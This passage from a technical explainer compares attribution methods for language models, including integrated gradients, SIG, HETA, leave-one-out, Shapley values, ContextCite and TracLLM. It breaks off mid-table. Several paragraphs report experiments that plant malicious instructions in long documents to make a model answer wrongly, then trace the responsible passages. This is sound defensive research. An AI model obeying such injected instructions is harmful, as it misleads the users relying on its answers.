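Input a strongly supports token 1 and almost as strongly opposes token 2, so its scores nearly cancel. Input b mildly supports both. The ranking depends on how one merges the rows:

| Merging rule | a | b | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.2 | 0.7 | b |
| Mean absolute score | 1.1 | 0.35 | a |
| Absolute scores, rescaled so each row sums to 1, then averaged | 0.76 | 0.24 | a |
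| Negative scores set to 0, rows rescaled to sum to 1, then averaged | 0.40 | 0.60 | b |

The sum is the right choice for finding which input supported the response as a whole. The span score adds log-probabilities, so an input that makes one token more likely and another less likely by the same amount leaves the probability of the full response unchanged. One backward pass computes the sum, but you can't tell from the sum that the input had two large effects.

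The mean absolute score instead shows which inputs the model was sensitive to anywhere in the response. An auditor who wants to know whether a job applicant's name affected a written assessment should look at absolute scores. If the name made some phrases more likely and others less likely, these effects could cancel and leave a total near zero, even though the name affected the assessment.

Something similar happened in an example from Miglani and colleagues. Their prompt described a lawyer named Dave who lives in Palm Coast, Florida, and they attributed the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking" to parts of that description. These are their scores for the city and the occupation, with the totals and means added:

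| | golfing | hiking | cooking | Sum | Mean absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Palm Coast** | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 | −0.07 | 0.74 |
| **lawyer** | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.33 |

Of the five scored parts of the description, "Palm Coast" has the largest mean absolute score and the sum closest to zero. The city made golf more likely and hiking less likely, so someone who saw only the sum would conclude that it was irrelevant.

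Absolute scores also have a weakness in long responses, because small errors can't cancel. Suppose an irrelevant input gets scores of +0.01 or −0.01 at random for each of 200 tokens, while another input gets 1.0 for one crucial token and zero for the rest. The irrelevant input has a mean absolute score of 0.01, while the other input's is only 0.005. Adding signed scores would rank them correctly in nearly every case. Taking the largest absolute score in each column would also rank them correctly, and it is a better way to find inputs that mattered for only one token.

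Rescaling each row to sum to one gives every response token the same total weight, including tokens that barely depended on the scored inputs. Suppose one token has scores of 2.0 for a and 1.0 for b, and another has 0.02 for a and 0.08 for b. The plain sums are 2.02 and 1.08, so a is well ahead. After rescaling, the rows are (0.67, 0.33) and (0.2, 0.8), and b is ahead with an average of 0.57 against 0.43. Inseq does this kind of rescaling by default. It is useful for reading one generated token at a time, since it shows each input's share, but the rescaled rows are unsuitable for summing to explain the whole response.

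*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* applies the last rule in the four-rule table before tracing influence through the generated tokens. It argues that negative scores would make the traced amounts unstable and cause information to cancel. But the rule also removes any opposition to a token, including the −1.0 for input a.

Merging input tokens into larger segments raises the same problem. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* measures both the overall size of the attributions in each segment of a model's reasoning and how consistent their direction is. Reporting both measures would also help with inputs a and b, since a would be strong but inconsistent and b weak but consistent.

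### Filling the table by row or by column

A backward pass starts from one output score and ends at every input, so it fills one row of the table. Removing an input and rescoring the response fills one column instead. One forward pass over the altered prompt and the original response gives a new log-probability for every response token, and subtracting these from the original values gives the column's entries. In the earlier example, removing "black" made only "noir" less likely, so the column for "black" would be 0, 0, 0 and 2.2.

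For each altered prompt, Captum's removal-based tool returns the log-probability of the whole response and of each token in it. By default, it feeds the response to the model one token at a time, as in generation. Captum's reference page, *LLM Attribution Classes*, describes a faster setting that scores the whole response in one pass but may give slightly different values.

The shortcut for gradients therefore saves no passes when a user removes each prompt token in turn. The model has to run on every altered prompt even to get only the totals, and the same runs also provide the full table. Merging inputs does save passes, because removing a paragraph as a unit takes one altered prompt instead of one for each of its tokens. Gradient methods need fewer backward passes if the user merges response tokens into one target, but merging inputs doesn't reduce the number.

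The direction of the pass causes this asymmetry, and gradients can also fill a column. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives, with a row for each response token's log-probability and a column for each number in the input embeddings. Backward and forward differentiation compute

$$v^{\mathsf{T}} J \qquad \text{and} \qquad J u$$

where $v$ assigns a weight to each response token and $u$ describes a change to the input. If $v$ is 1 for "noir" and 0 for the other words, the backward calculation gives the row for "noir". If $v$ is 1 everywhere, it gives the column totals, which is the linearity argument again. The forward calculation takes a change to one input and computes its effect on all the response tokens. If $u$ contains the embedding of "black" at that word's position and zeros elsewhere, the result is the complete gradient-times-input column for "black".

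A column computed from derivatives still differs from one computed by removal, because derivatives only describe the model's behavior near the real input. Whichever method fills the cells, rows suit a long prompt with a short answer, and columns suit a prompt with a few large parts and a long response. Explaining a single "yes" in terms of a 2,000-token contract takes one backward pass, while removing the contract's tokens one by one takes 2,000 altered prompts. For a prompt of five documents and a 1,000-token response, five altered prompts are enough to show how each document affected every response token.

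## Averaging gradients between a baseline and the input

A single gradient can miss an input that matters, because at the real input the score may no longer respond to something that produced it. Take the function

$$f(x) = \min(x, 1)$$

at $x = 2$, with a baseline of 0. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is 0 too, even though the output is 1 higher than at the baseline and $x$ is the only input. The usual name for this is saturation. The example is from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They argued that if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. Gradients break this rule.

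Text models can saturate because of redundancy. In the made-up score for "noir", $F = 2b + c + d - cd$, either "chien" or "dog" is enough to show that the noun is masculine. When both are present, the derivatives with respect to $c$ and $d$, which are $1 - d$ and $1 - c$, are both 0. Gradient times input therefore gives "black" its 2 points but gives "chien" and "dog" nothing, even though together they add 1 point to the score.

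Confidence has a similar effect. The gradient of a token's log-probability weights each alternative token by its probability, and these weights add up to $1 - p_y$. If the model gives "noir" a probability of 0.99, the weights total only 0.01, so the gradient tends to be tiny for every input. The ranking for that token may stay the same, because all its scores shrink together. But in a sum over the whole response, the tokens that the prompt made nearly certain contribute very little.

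### Deriving integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient over the whole way from the baseline to the input. Let $x'$ be the baseline and let $\alpha$ run from 0 to 1, so that $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$. The total change in the score is the integral of its rate of change along the line, and the chain rule splits that rate into one term per feature:

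$$F(x) - F(x') = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha} F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Each term of the last sum is the integrated-gradients score of one feature, which is the feature's change from baseline to input times its average gradient along the path. The scores satisfy completeness because they add up to $F(x) - F(x')$ by construction. The derivation requires $F$ to be continuous, with a gradient that jumps only at a negligible set of points.

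For $\min(x, 1)$, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which matches the change in the function's output.

In the sentiment classifier $f = x_2 + x_1 x_2$, "very" is 1 and "good" is 3. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the gradient is $3\alpha$ for "very" and $1 + \alpha$ for "good", and both average 1.5. Multiplying these averages by the input values gives scores of 1.5 for "very" and 4.5 for "good". They add up to the classifier's output of 6, whereas the gradient times input scores added up to 9. For "noir", the method gives 2 points to "black" and half a point each to "chien" and "dog".

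The straight line is one of many possible paths. Raising "good" from 0 to 3 first and then "very" from 0 to 1 gives each word 3 points. In the opposite order, "very" gets nothing and "good" gets 6. Both paths satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with the same role and the same values.

Other researchers later found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, cite these counterexamples and give four other sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies. One can still reasonably prefer a different method. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the whole line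 from the baseline to the input, while Shapley values split the credit evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these results "somewhat subjective".

### How many steps

In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over $n$ points on the line. Each point is one integration step and takes a forward and a backward pass. The original paper takes the right-hand end of each of $n$ equal intervals:

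$$s_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{n}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

The result depends on where the points fall. For $\min(x, 1)$ between 0 and 2:

| Rule | Points | Gradients | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right endpoint | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 right endpoints | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8 |
| 4 midpoints | 0.25, 0.75, 1.25, 1.75 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.0 |

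With one step evaluated at its right endpoint, integrated gradients uses only the gradient at the real input. If the baseline is also zero, the result is exactly gradient times input, a form of single-pass saliency. The four midpoints give the right answer partly by luck. With five midpoints, the middle one would fall on the corner at $x = 1$, where the gradient is undefined, and the score would be 0.8 or 1.2 depending on the software's convention.

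Completeness requires the scores to sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, so comparing the two values checks the approximation. The difference is the completeness error, which is 20% for the five right endpoints above. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually reduced this error to 5% or less, and they recommend adding steps until it is small.

They also applied the method to an LSTM translator, a recurrent network of the kind that preceded transformers, and attributed the probability of each output token to the English source. The results looked sensible, with "und" mostly attributed to "and" and "Morgen" to "morning", but they didn't test this numerically. Translation took more steps, 100 to 1,000 per attribution, because, they write, the network is highly nonlinear. At that rate, a full table for a four-token response takes 400 to 4,000 gradient computations, and one run on the span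 score takes 100 to 1,000. The steps don't depend on one another, so a computer can process many at once, but the run time is still substantial for long responses.

### What lies between a word and its baseline

In an image, a point halfway to a black baseline is a darker version of the same picture, but text has no equivalent. Halfway along the line, the embedding of the word "black" is an equal mix of "black" and the baseline, which corresponds to no word, and the other words' embeddings are mixed in the same way. Near the baseline, the model's input is barely a sentence, yet the gradients there count as much in the average as those close to the real text.

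The score also depends on the baseline. For $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$, the score is 1 with a baseline of 0, 0.5 with a baseline of 0.5, and 0 with a baseline of 1. All three scores are correct, but each compares the input with a different baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues used the zero embedding as the baseline for text. They concede that it isn't a valid input, but argue that training gives unimportant words embeddings with small norms, which makes zero a natural limit for "no information".

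Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that an untrained padding vector could lie close to the embedding of a meaningful word. He prefers the mask token, which replaces missing words when models such as BERT are trained. In his tests, integrated gradients did much better with a mask baseline than with a padding baseline. Most decoder-only text generators have no mask token, so they can't use this baseline.

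### Discretized Integrated Gradients

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, tried to keep the intermediate points near real words. Their method, DIG, replaces the straight line with a path that bends towards words in the vocabulary:

1. For each word in the vocabulary, find the words with the nearest embeddings.
2. Starting at the real word, choose one of its neighbours as an anchor.
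3. Keep each coordinate of the anchor that lies between the real word and the baseline. Replace any other coordinate with the real word's value, moved $1/m$ of the way to the baseline, where $m$ is the number of steps.
4. Use the result as a point on the path and search again from the anchor, until there are $m$ points.
5. At each point, multiply the gradient by the distance to the next point, coordinate by coordinate, and add up the products.

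Suppose the word is at (4, 4), the baseline is at (0, 0), and the path has four steps. If the anchor is at (3, 5), its first coordinate can stay, but its second lies outside the range from 0 to 4 and is replaced with $4 - 4/4 = 3$, which gives the point (3, 3). This adjustment ensures that no coordinate moves away from the baseline and back.

The greedy rule for choosing the anchor picks the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment, while the MaxCount rule picks the one with the most coordinates already in range. On sentiment sentences with BERT, the average distance from a path point to the nearest word was 0.302 for integrated gradients, 0.249 for the greedy rule and 0.173 for MaxCount. The greedy rule nevertheless did better on average in the tests of attribution quality, which is evidence against the idea that closeness to real words is what matters.

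Sanyal and Ren tested DIG on nine combinations of three classifiers (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) and three sets of film reviews, using padding as the baseline. They report that DIG beat the other gradient methods in eight of the nine. One of their measures, comprehensiveness, is the fall in the predicted class's probability after removing the top-scoring 20% of words. For DistilBERT on SST2, a set of short review sentences, comprehensiveness rose from 0.248 with integrated gradients to 0.310 with the greedy version of DIG.

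### Sequential Integrated Gradients

Enguehard's method, SIG, addresses the other problem, that all words fade together. It moves one word at a time:

1. Replace word $i$ with the mask token and leave the rest of the sentence as it is.
2. Average the gradients on the straight line from this sentence back to the original, and compute word $i$'s score as usual.
3. Repeat for every other word, then rescale the scores.

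A sentence of 25 words, the average length in SST2, with 50 steps per word takes 1,250 gradient computations instead of 50.

Enguehard used the same three classifiers and the same review sets as Sanyal and Ren, but with the mask token as the baseline. The table shows comprehensiveness on SST2, where higher is better:

| Method | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.112 | 0.076 | 0.092 |
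| DIG | 0.384 | 0.263 | 0.287 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.445 | 0.405 | 0.345 |
| SIG | 0.473 | 0.440 | 0.392 |

He also measured sufficiency, which keeps only the top 20% of words, and the change in log-probability from masking the top 20%. Across all three measures, three models and three datasets, SIG beat integrated gradients in 23 of 27 comparisons. Integrated gradients beat DIG in 26 of 27, so DIG's advantage disappeared once both methods used the mask token. The baseline seems to have mattered more than the path's shape.

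SIG also outperformed integrated gradients when both used about the same amount of computation. For BERT on SST2, SIG with 10 steps per word reached a comprehensiveness of 0.373, while integrated gradients with 250 steps reached 0.352. Increasing the steps from 50 to 250 reduced the completeness error of integrated gradients from 0.304 to 0.055 but raised its comprehensiveness by only 0.007.

There is a much cheaper way to get SIG's scores. Completeness holds for each word's path separately, so if $\bar{x}^{\,i}$ is the sentence with word $i$ masked, the word's score before rescaling is

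$$s_i = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^{\,i})$$

The right-hand side is the change in the score from masking one word, so it needs no gradients. Computing it for every word takes one forward pass per word plus one for the original sentence. For 25 words, that is 26 forward passes instead of 250 or 1,250 gradient computations, and the result has no step error. The integral would be worth computing only to get separate scores for the numbers within an embedding. The formula also affects how to interpret SIG's results, because SIG indirectly measures the effect of masking words, which the tests measure directly. Enguehard's comparison didn't include plain masking.

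Seen this way, SIG has the weaknesses of masking. It handles $\min(x, 1)$ correctly, because going all the way to the baseline gets past the flat part. But it fails on redundancy, as the score for "noir" shows:

| Word | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | SIG, before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| black | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| dog | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| chien | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Masking "dog" or "chien" changes nothing while the other word is still there. Only a method that changes both words at once can detect that they matter together. Integrated gradients does this because it interpolates the whole sentence between the baseline and the input, which SIG was designed to avoid.

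All these tests used sentiment classifiers built on BERT and its relatives, which read a whole text at once and output a label rather than generate text. Enguehard suggests that SIG could explain models like GPT-2 one token at a time, with padding as the baseline, but he didn't try it. Computing time would be a problem, because explaining 2,000 IMDB reviews, which are much longer than SST2 sentences, took about five days per model for BERT and RoBERTa on one modest GPU.

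### When the model switches experts on the way

Completeness requires a continuous score, and some current language models don't provide one. For example, a function that is 0 below $x = 1$ and 1 from there on has a gradient of 0 on both sides of the jump. Integrated gradients therefore gives $x$ an attribution of 0 however many steps it uses, even though the output changes by 1 between the baseline and the input.

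Mixture-of-experts models contain jumps like this. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores the experts for every token, keeps the best few and mixes their outputs in proportion to their scores. As the input moves from the baseline to the real text, these proportions change smoothly, but one expert can abruptly replace another, and the gradients don't account for that switch.

Nguyen measured the effect on OLMoE-1B-7B with 60 questions. The completeness error is the sum of the absolute gaps for all generated tokens, divided by the sum of the absolute score changes that the attributions should have explained. In one version, the router selected experts again at every integration step. In the other, it reused the selection from the real input at every step, so only the experts' proportions could vary.

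With fresh selection, the median error was 56% at 20 steps, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200. An error above 100% means the sum of the scores was off by more than the true difference itself. With the selection frozen, the error fell steadily, from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. It was lower than with fresh selection for all 60 questions at 50 steps and for 57 of them at 200. So the advice to increase the number of steps until the scores sum to the true difference fails on this model unless one freezes the selection.

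However, near the baseline, the frozen model uses experts that the real model wouldn't use, so the attribution describes a model whose routing can't respond to the input. If a prompt word mattered mainly because it sent a token to a different expert, the attribution will miss that effect.

The remaining 17% is also unexplained. Nguyen's code reproduced the exact answer on a linear model, which is evidence against a simple bug. Rounding may account for part of the error, because the experiment ran in a 16-bit number format. Shorter trials on two other mixture-of-experts models, Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral, showed a similar pattern. Errors were large and erratic with fresh selection, and freezing the selection made a clear difference but did not give a clean result.

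For contrast, Nguyen ran the same method on Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model. This model also makes discrete choices, about which masked positions to fill in first, but it makes them during generation. The attribution replays those choices, so they don't change along the path from the baseline to the input.

| Integration steps | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
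| Base model | 97% | 88% | 47% | 26% | 18% | | | |
| Instruction-tuned model | 128% | 72% | 74% | 27% | 21% | 24% | 15% | 13% |

The error mostly declines as the number of steps increases. Steerling and OLMoE also differ in size, architecture and training data, so this comparison alone can't show that discrete choices explain the difference. The frozen-routing experiment is better evidence because it changes only one thing within one model. Neither model's error came near the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues reached with at most 300 steps on 2017-era networks. A large error doesn't by itself make the ranking of the inputs useless, and faithfulness tests are needed to judge whether the ranking is useful.

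### Adding second derivatives

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, ICLR 2026), which presents a method for decoder-only models, argues that averaging gradients isn't enough. One of its examples is $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ with the input at (0, 0) and the baseline at (−1, −1). The function is 0 along the whole line between them, so integrated gradients assigns 0 to both inputs, although raising $x_1$ to 2.1 would raise the output.

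This objection is weak, because the output is the same at the baseline and the input, so there is no difference to distribute. Integrated gradients explains why the input's score differs from the baseline's, which is a different question from what could change the score.

HETA scores input token $i$ for one target token as

$$s_i = M_i \left( \beta S_i + \gamma I_i \right)$$

with $\beta = \gamma = 0.5$ by default. The three parts are:

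- $M_i$, the share of attention that flows from token $i$ to the target's position through all the layers, weighted by the size of the vectors that the attention carries
- $S_i$, the size of the second derivatives of the target's log-probability with respect to token $i$'s embedding
- $I_i$, the difference between the model's predictions with and without token $i$ masked, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

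None of these can be negative, so HETA can't distinguish tokens that supported the target from tokens that opposed it.

The second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian. For 512 tokens with embeddings of 4,096 numbers each, it would have over four trillion entries. HETA estimates $S_i$ without building this matrix by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors, which takes computation comparable to a few gradients.

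Second derivatives don't solve saturation. At $x = 2$, $\min(x, 1)$ is flat, so its second derivative is also 0. Second derivatives could help with redundancy, since for "noir" the second derivative with respect to "chien" and "dog" together is −1. But HETA's estimate leaves out such cross-terms because it restricts both the random vector and the result to a single token's embedding, even though the definition in an appendix to the paper includes them. Both examples therefore depend on the masking term to detect what the gradient missed, and masking also misses it for "chien" and "dog".

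For each target response token, HETA requires several Hessian products and one masked forward pass for every input token. To explain a longer span, it computes the scores for each target separately and adds them. It can't run once on the span score because it isn't linear in the score. Several targets can share the masked passes, however.

Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on four models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and report that it came first on every measure of faithfulness, though by widely varying margins. On a test that perturbs the input in proportion to the attribution scores, HETA scored 10.3 for GPT-J on one dataset, while none of the nine other methods exceeded 2.05. On a more conventional test that deletes the top-scoring tokens, with the same model and dataset, HETA scored 0.60, the next-best method 0.59 and integrated gradients 0.52.

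Some of the other figures are inconsistent. One measure is the share of attribution on the relevant evidence minus the share on an irrelevant passage. The shares sum to 1, so the result can't exceed 1, but the paper reports values from 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA.

The run times are also hard to believe. The paper reports 455 seconds per 1,000 examples for the full method on GPT-J, or under half a second per example, and gives the same figure for texts of 512 and 1,024 tokens. Masking each token of a 512-token text in turn takes 512 forward passes. For a model with 6 billion parameters, at roughly two operations per parameter and token, that is about $3 \times 10^{15}$ operations, which would take ten seconds on the paper's A100 GPU at its peak speed. Reusing the computation for tokens before the masked one would roughly halve that time, but the Hessian products would add to it.

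The paper's ablations suggest that the second derivatives matter least. One test moved evidence from one text into another inside the model and checked whether any of the five top-scoring tokens belonged to that evidence. The full method succeeded in 86% of cases, compared with 77% without the second derivatives, 73% without the masking term, and 70% without the attention term.

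## Removing or replacing parts of the input

Another way to find out whether a model relied on a passage is to remove the passage from the prompt and run the model again. This requires only forward passes, so it works even when a user can't compute the model's gradients. Choosing what to remove is hard because two sentences can matter together without mattering separately, and a prompt of 100 sentences has about $10^{30}$ subsets.

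### Leaving out one part at a time

Leave-one-out removes each part of the prompt in turn and rescores the response. If $F$ is the span score and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt without part $i$, the score of that part is

$$s_i = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus i})$$

The parts removed or replaced can be tokens, sentences or whole documents. The method takes one forward pass per part, plus one for the original prompt. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds this up by scoring groups of parts first and by using a smaller model in place of the original.

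If the goal is to find the single part whose removal lowers the span score most, leave-one-out is exact, because it measures that quantity directly. But it fails when two passages say the same thing, just as masking missed "dog" and "chien". Suppose a prompt asks when a museum opens and contains three passages. Passage A says that it opens at nine, passage B is a timetable with the same opening time, and passage C lists ticket prices. The model answers "nine", with these made-up probabilities:

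| Passages in the prompt | Probability of "nine" | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| B and C | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| A and C | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| A and B | 0.87 | −0.14 |
| C | 0.02 | −3.91 |

Leave-one-out assigns scores of 0.02 to A, 0.02 to B and 0.03 to C, the ticket prices. C therefore ranks first, although removing A and B together would lower the log-probability by 3.81.

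Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, inserted the same malicious instruction at five random places in a long document, so that the model gave a wrong answer, and then used attribution methods to find the passages responsible. On documents from the MuSiQue question-answering dataset, only 17% of the passages that leave-one-out picked contained any of the instruction. Removing one copy hardly changed the answer while the other four remained.

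The opposite procedure is to give the model one passage at a time as its entire context and measure how likely the original response is. In the same test, 94% of the passages this single-text method picked were correct. In the museum example, it would find both A and B. But it fails when the model has to combine passages. In an example from Wang and colleagues, "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie" together imply that Alice is taller than Charlie, but neither passage is enough by itself.

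| Method | Either passage is enough | Both passages are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | misses both | finds both |
| Single text | finds both | misses both |
| Shapley values | split the credit | split the credit |

Shapley values handle both cases by averaging over the orders in which the passages could be added to the prompt. In the museum example, with C always present, whichever of A and B comes first raises the log-probability by 3.78 and the other adds 0.02, so each gets an average of 1.90. For longer prompts, there are far too many possible orders to evaluate, so software samples some at random. Each sampled order takes about one forward pass per passage.

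*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids sampling by computing Shapley values for a simpler predictor instead of the language model. It stores each token of the context with a numerical representation of the words before it. To explain a response token, it finds the stored tokens whose preceding words are most similar to the words before that token, and predicts what comes next by a vote among them. Computing exact Shapley values for this vote takes time proportional to the square of the number of stored tokens, instead of growing exponentially. The paper reports that accuracy at finding the evidence for individual response tokens improved by 11–23% on two datasets. Because the scores explain the vote and not the language model, they are good evidence that a passage resembles the response, but weaker evidence that the model used it.

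### Perturbing a black-box translator

An early method for sequence-to-sequence models changes many words at once and treats the model as a black box. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017), in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, proposed this procedure:

1. Generate variants of the source sentence with a variational autoencoder. This network compresses a sentence into a list of numbers, and slightly different numbers decode into similar sentences.
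2. Have the model translate every variant.
3. For each word of the original translation, estimate how its presence in the new translations depends on which of the original source words are present in the variants.
4. Draw the estimates as a graph linking source words to output words, then divide the graph into groups so that the links cut between groups are as weak as possible.

The third step uses logistic regression. For output word $j$, the model is

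$$P(y_j \text{ appears}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \theta_{ij} z_i\Big)$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if source word $i$ is still in the variant and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. A large $\theta_{ij}$ links the two words. If "noir" keeps appearing in translations of variants that contain "black" and rarely appears otherwise, the coefficient linking them will be large. Each coefficient has an uncertainty interval, and the division into groups takes these intervals into account, so that a few poorly estimated links don't determine the result.

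Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola fix the number of variants in advance, at 50 or 100 in their experiments on translation and dialogue. Because their method needs only inputs and outputs, they could apply it to Microsoft's Azure translation service, their own neural translator and a human translator.

The most informative test in "A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models" planted a false association in a translation model. The training data included about 6,000 English sentences with "However" added to the start and French translations that used the informal "tu", mixed with a million examples that didn't contain "However". The trained model translated "However, you might think this is good" with "tu", and the method found a strong link between the two words. Removing "However" made the model switch to the formal register, which directly confirmed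 the explanation. Most of the paper's other evidence from translation is a visual comparison with attention weights, which is much weaker.

The method generates new translations instead of rescoring the original one, so a word can count as absent when the model has only replaced it with a synonym. The variants can also be poor. At a setting that allows larger changes, one variant of "Students said they looked forward to his class" is "Students said attended navigate to work as deep".

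### Removing random subsets

*ContextCite* also fits a simple model to the results of many changes, but it removes whole sentences and rescores the original response. It calls the removable parts of the prompt sources. The loop is short:

1. Choose a random subset of the sources, with each source having a 50% chance of staying.
2. Run the model on the shortened prompt and record the probability $p$ of the original response.
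3. Repeat this a fixed number of times, such as 32.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the results from which sources were present, and use its weights as the attribution scores.

The linear model predicts the logit, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, instead of $p$, because a sum of weights can be any number and the logit, unlike a probability, has no upper or lower limit. For a long response, $p$ is tiny and the logit is almost the same as the log-probability, so the method in effect explains the span score.

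An ordinary linear fit would need at least as many trials as there are sources. ContextCite uses LASSO, which chooses the weights $w$ and a constant $b$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \Big( g_t - b - \sum_i w_i v_{ti} \Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

Here $g_t$ is the logit in trial $t$, and $v_{ti}$ is 1 if source $i$ was present and 0 if not. The last term penalises non-zero weights, so most weights become exactly zero. This suits the problem because a statement in a response usually depends on only a few sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which applies the same technique to tokens, notes that the fit can then succeed with fewer trials than sources. In theory, the number of trials needed is roughly proportional to the number of relevant sources times the logarithm of the total number of sources.

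In one example, 32 trials were enough for a context of 98 sentences. The paper compared ContextCite with leave-one-out, attention weights, gradient size and text similarity, using two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and three datasets of questions and news summaries. With 32 trials, ContextCite matched or beat all four, both at finding sources whose removal made the response less likely and at predicting the effect of removing random subsets. Attention weights came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi. The longer the text, the more passes leave-one-out needs compared with ContextCite. The news articles averaged about 32 sentences, so both methods took about the same number of passes, but the Wikipedia articles in one of the question sets averaged about 166.

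The same trials can explain any part of the response, so explaining a different sentence only requires a new linear fit. But like other methods that hold the prefix fixed, ContextCite can miss the influence that the input has on a sentence by changing earlier parts of the response.

*AttriBoT* describes ContextCite's linear model as an approximation of leave-one-out. The two can give very different answers, though, because ContextCite measures a source's average effect when about half of the others are missing. Take the museum example again, with passage C always present. Fitting the linear model to all four combinations of A and B, without the LASSO penalty, gives each passage a weight of about 3.0. Leave-one-out on the same logit scale gives them 0.2. The linear model correctly identifies both passages, but it predicts the probabilities badly:

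| Passages with the opening time | Actual probability | Linear model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| One | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Neither | 0.02 | 0.08 |

A linear model can't represent that either passage is enough, so it predicts a large drop when one is removed. ContextCite's paper acknowledges that repeated information could break the linear assumption, and suggests testing the fit on a few extra subsets. It measures fit by the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities, which would miss the error in the museum example because the predictions are in the right order. Comparing the predicted values with the actual ones would reveal it.

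Redundancy also lowers the scores. If $m$ passages contain the same information and any one is enough, a passage makes a difference only when the other $m - 1$ are all absent. When each passage has a 50% chance of being kept, this happens in $1/2^{m-1}$ of subsets. With five copies, each one's weight is therefore a sixteenth of their joint effect, whereas Shapley values would give each a fifth.

This may explain two results that seem to conflict. The ContextCite paper reports that the method ranked an injected malicious instruction first more than 95% of the time, although two of the test sets had only 20 and 22 examples. When Wang and colleagues injected five copies on MuSiQue, 72% of the passages ContextCite picked were correct, even with 500 trials.

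A source can support the response and still get a low score. If a model learned in training that Paris is the capital of France, removing a sentence containing that fact will change little. ContextCite identifies the sources that caused the response, so a reader who wants citations for checking facts may need a different tool.

### Narrowing down a long prompt

Scoring every word of a long prompt separately wastes most of the passes on irrelevant text. MExGen, a multi-level explanation method from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, first scores large units such as sentences. It then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores those, stopping at the level of detail the user chose. For an article of 40 sentences with 20 words each, leave-one-out on words would take 800 altered prompts. Scoring the 40 sentences and then the 60 words in the top three takes 100.

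At each level, MExGen can use leave-one-out or less compute-intensive versions of two other methods. One fits a linear model to prompts with only a few units missing, and the other computes each unit's Shapley value using only nearby units. For summarisation and question answering, Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that MExGen's explanations are more faithful than those from available alternatives, including explanations written by the model itself.

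Wang and colleagues' TracLLM applies the same idea to much longer contexts and returns a fixed number $K$ of passages:

1. Split the context in half, then split the halves, and so on until there are more than $K$ groups of passages.
2. Score each group by its joint contribution to the response, for example with Shapley values.
3. Keep the $K$ highest-scoring groups and discard the rest.
4. Split the remaining groups in half and return to the scoring step. Stop when every remaining group is a single passage.

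With 1,024 passages and $K = 2$, the search begins with four groups of 256. It scores four groups in each of nine rounds, which makes 36 group scores instead of 1,024 passage scores. However, a group score can take many forward passes, and the prompts in the early rounds are long.

TracLLM also averages only the largest 20% of a group's contributions when they vary with the order in which groups enter the prompt. In the example about heights, this ignores the orders in which a statement has no effect because the other statement is still missing. TracLLM then runs the search with leave-one-out, the single-text method and Shapley values, and takes each passage's highest score. This makes important passages easier to detect, but the scores no longer satisfy completeness.

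These results are for Llama-3.1-8B on MuSiQue with five copies of the malicious instruction. Each method picked five passages, and precision is the share of those passages that contained part of the instruction.

| Method | Precision | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.06 | 9 |
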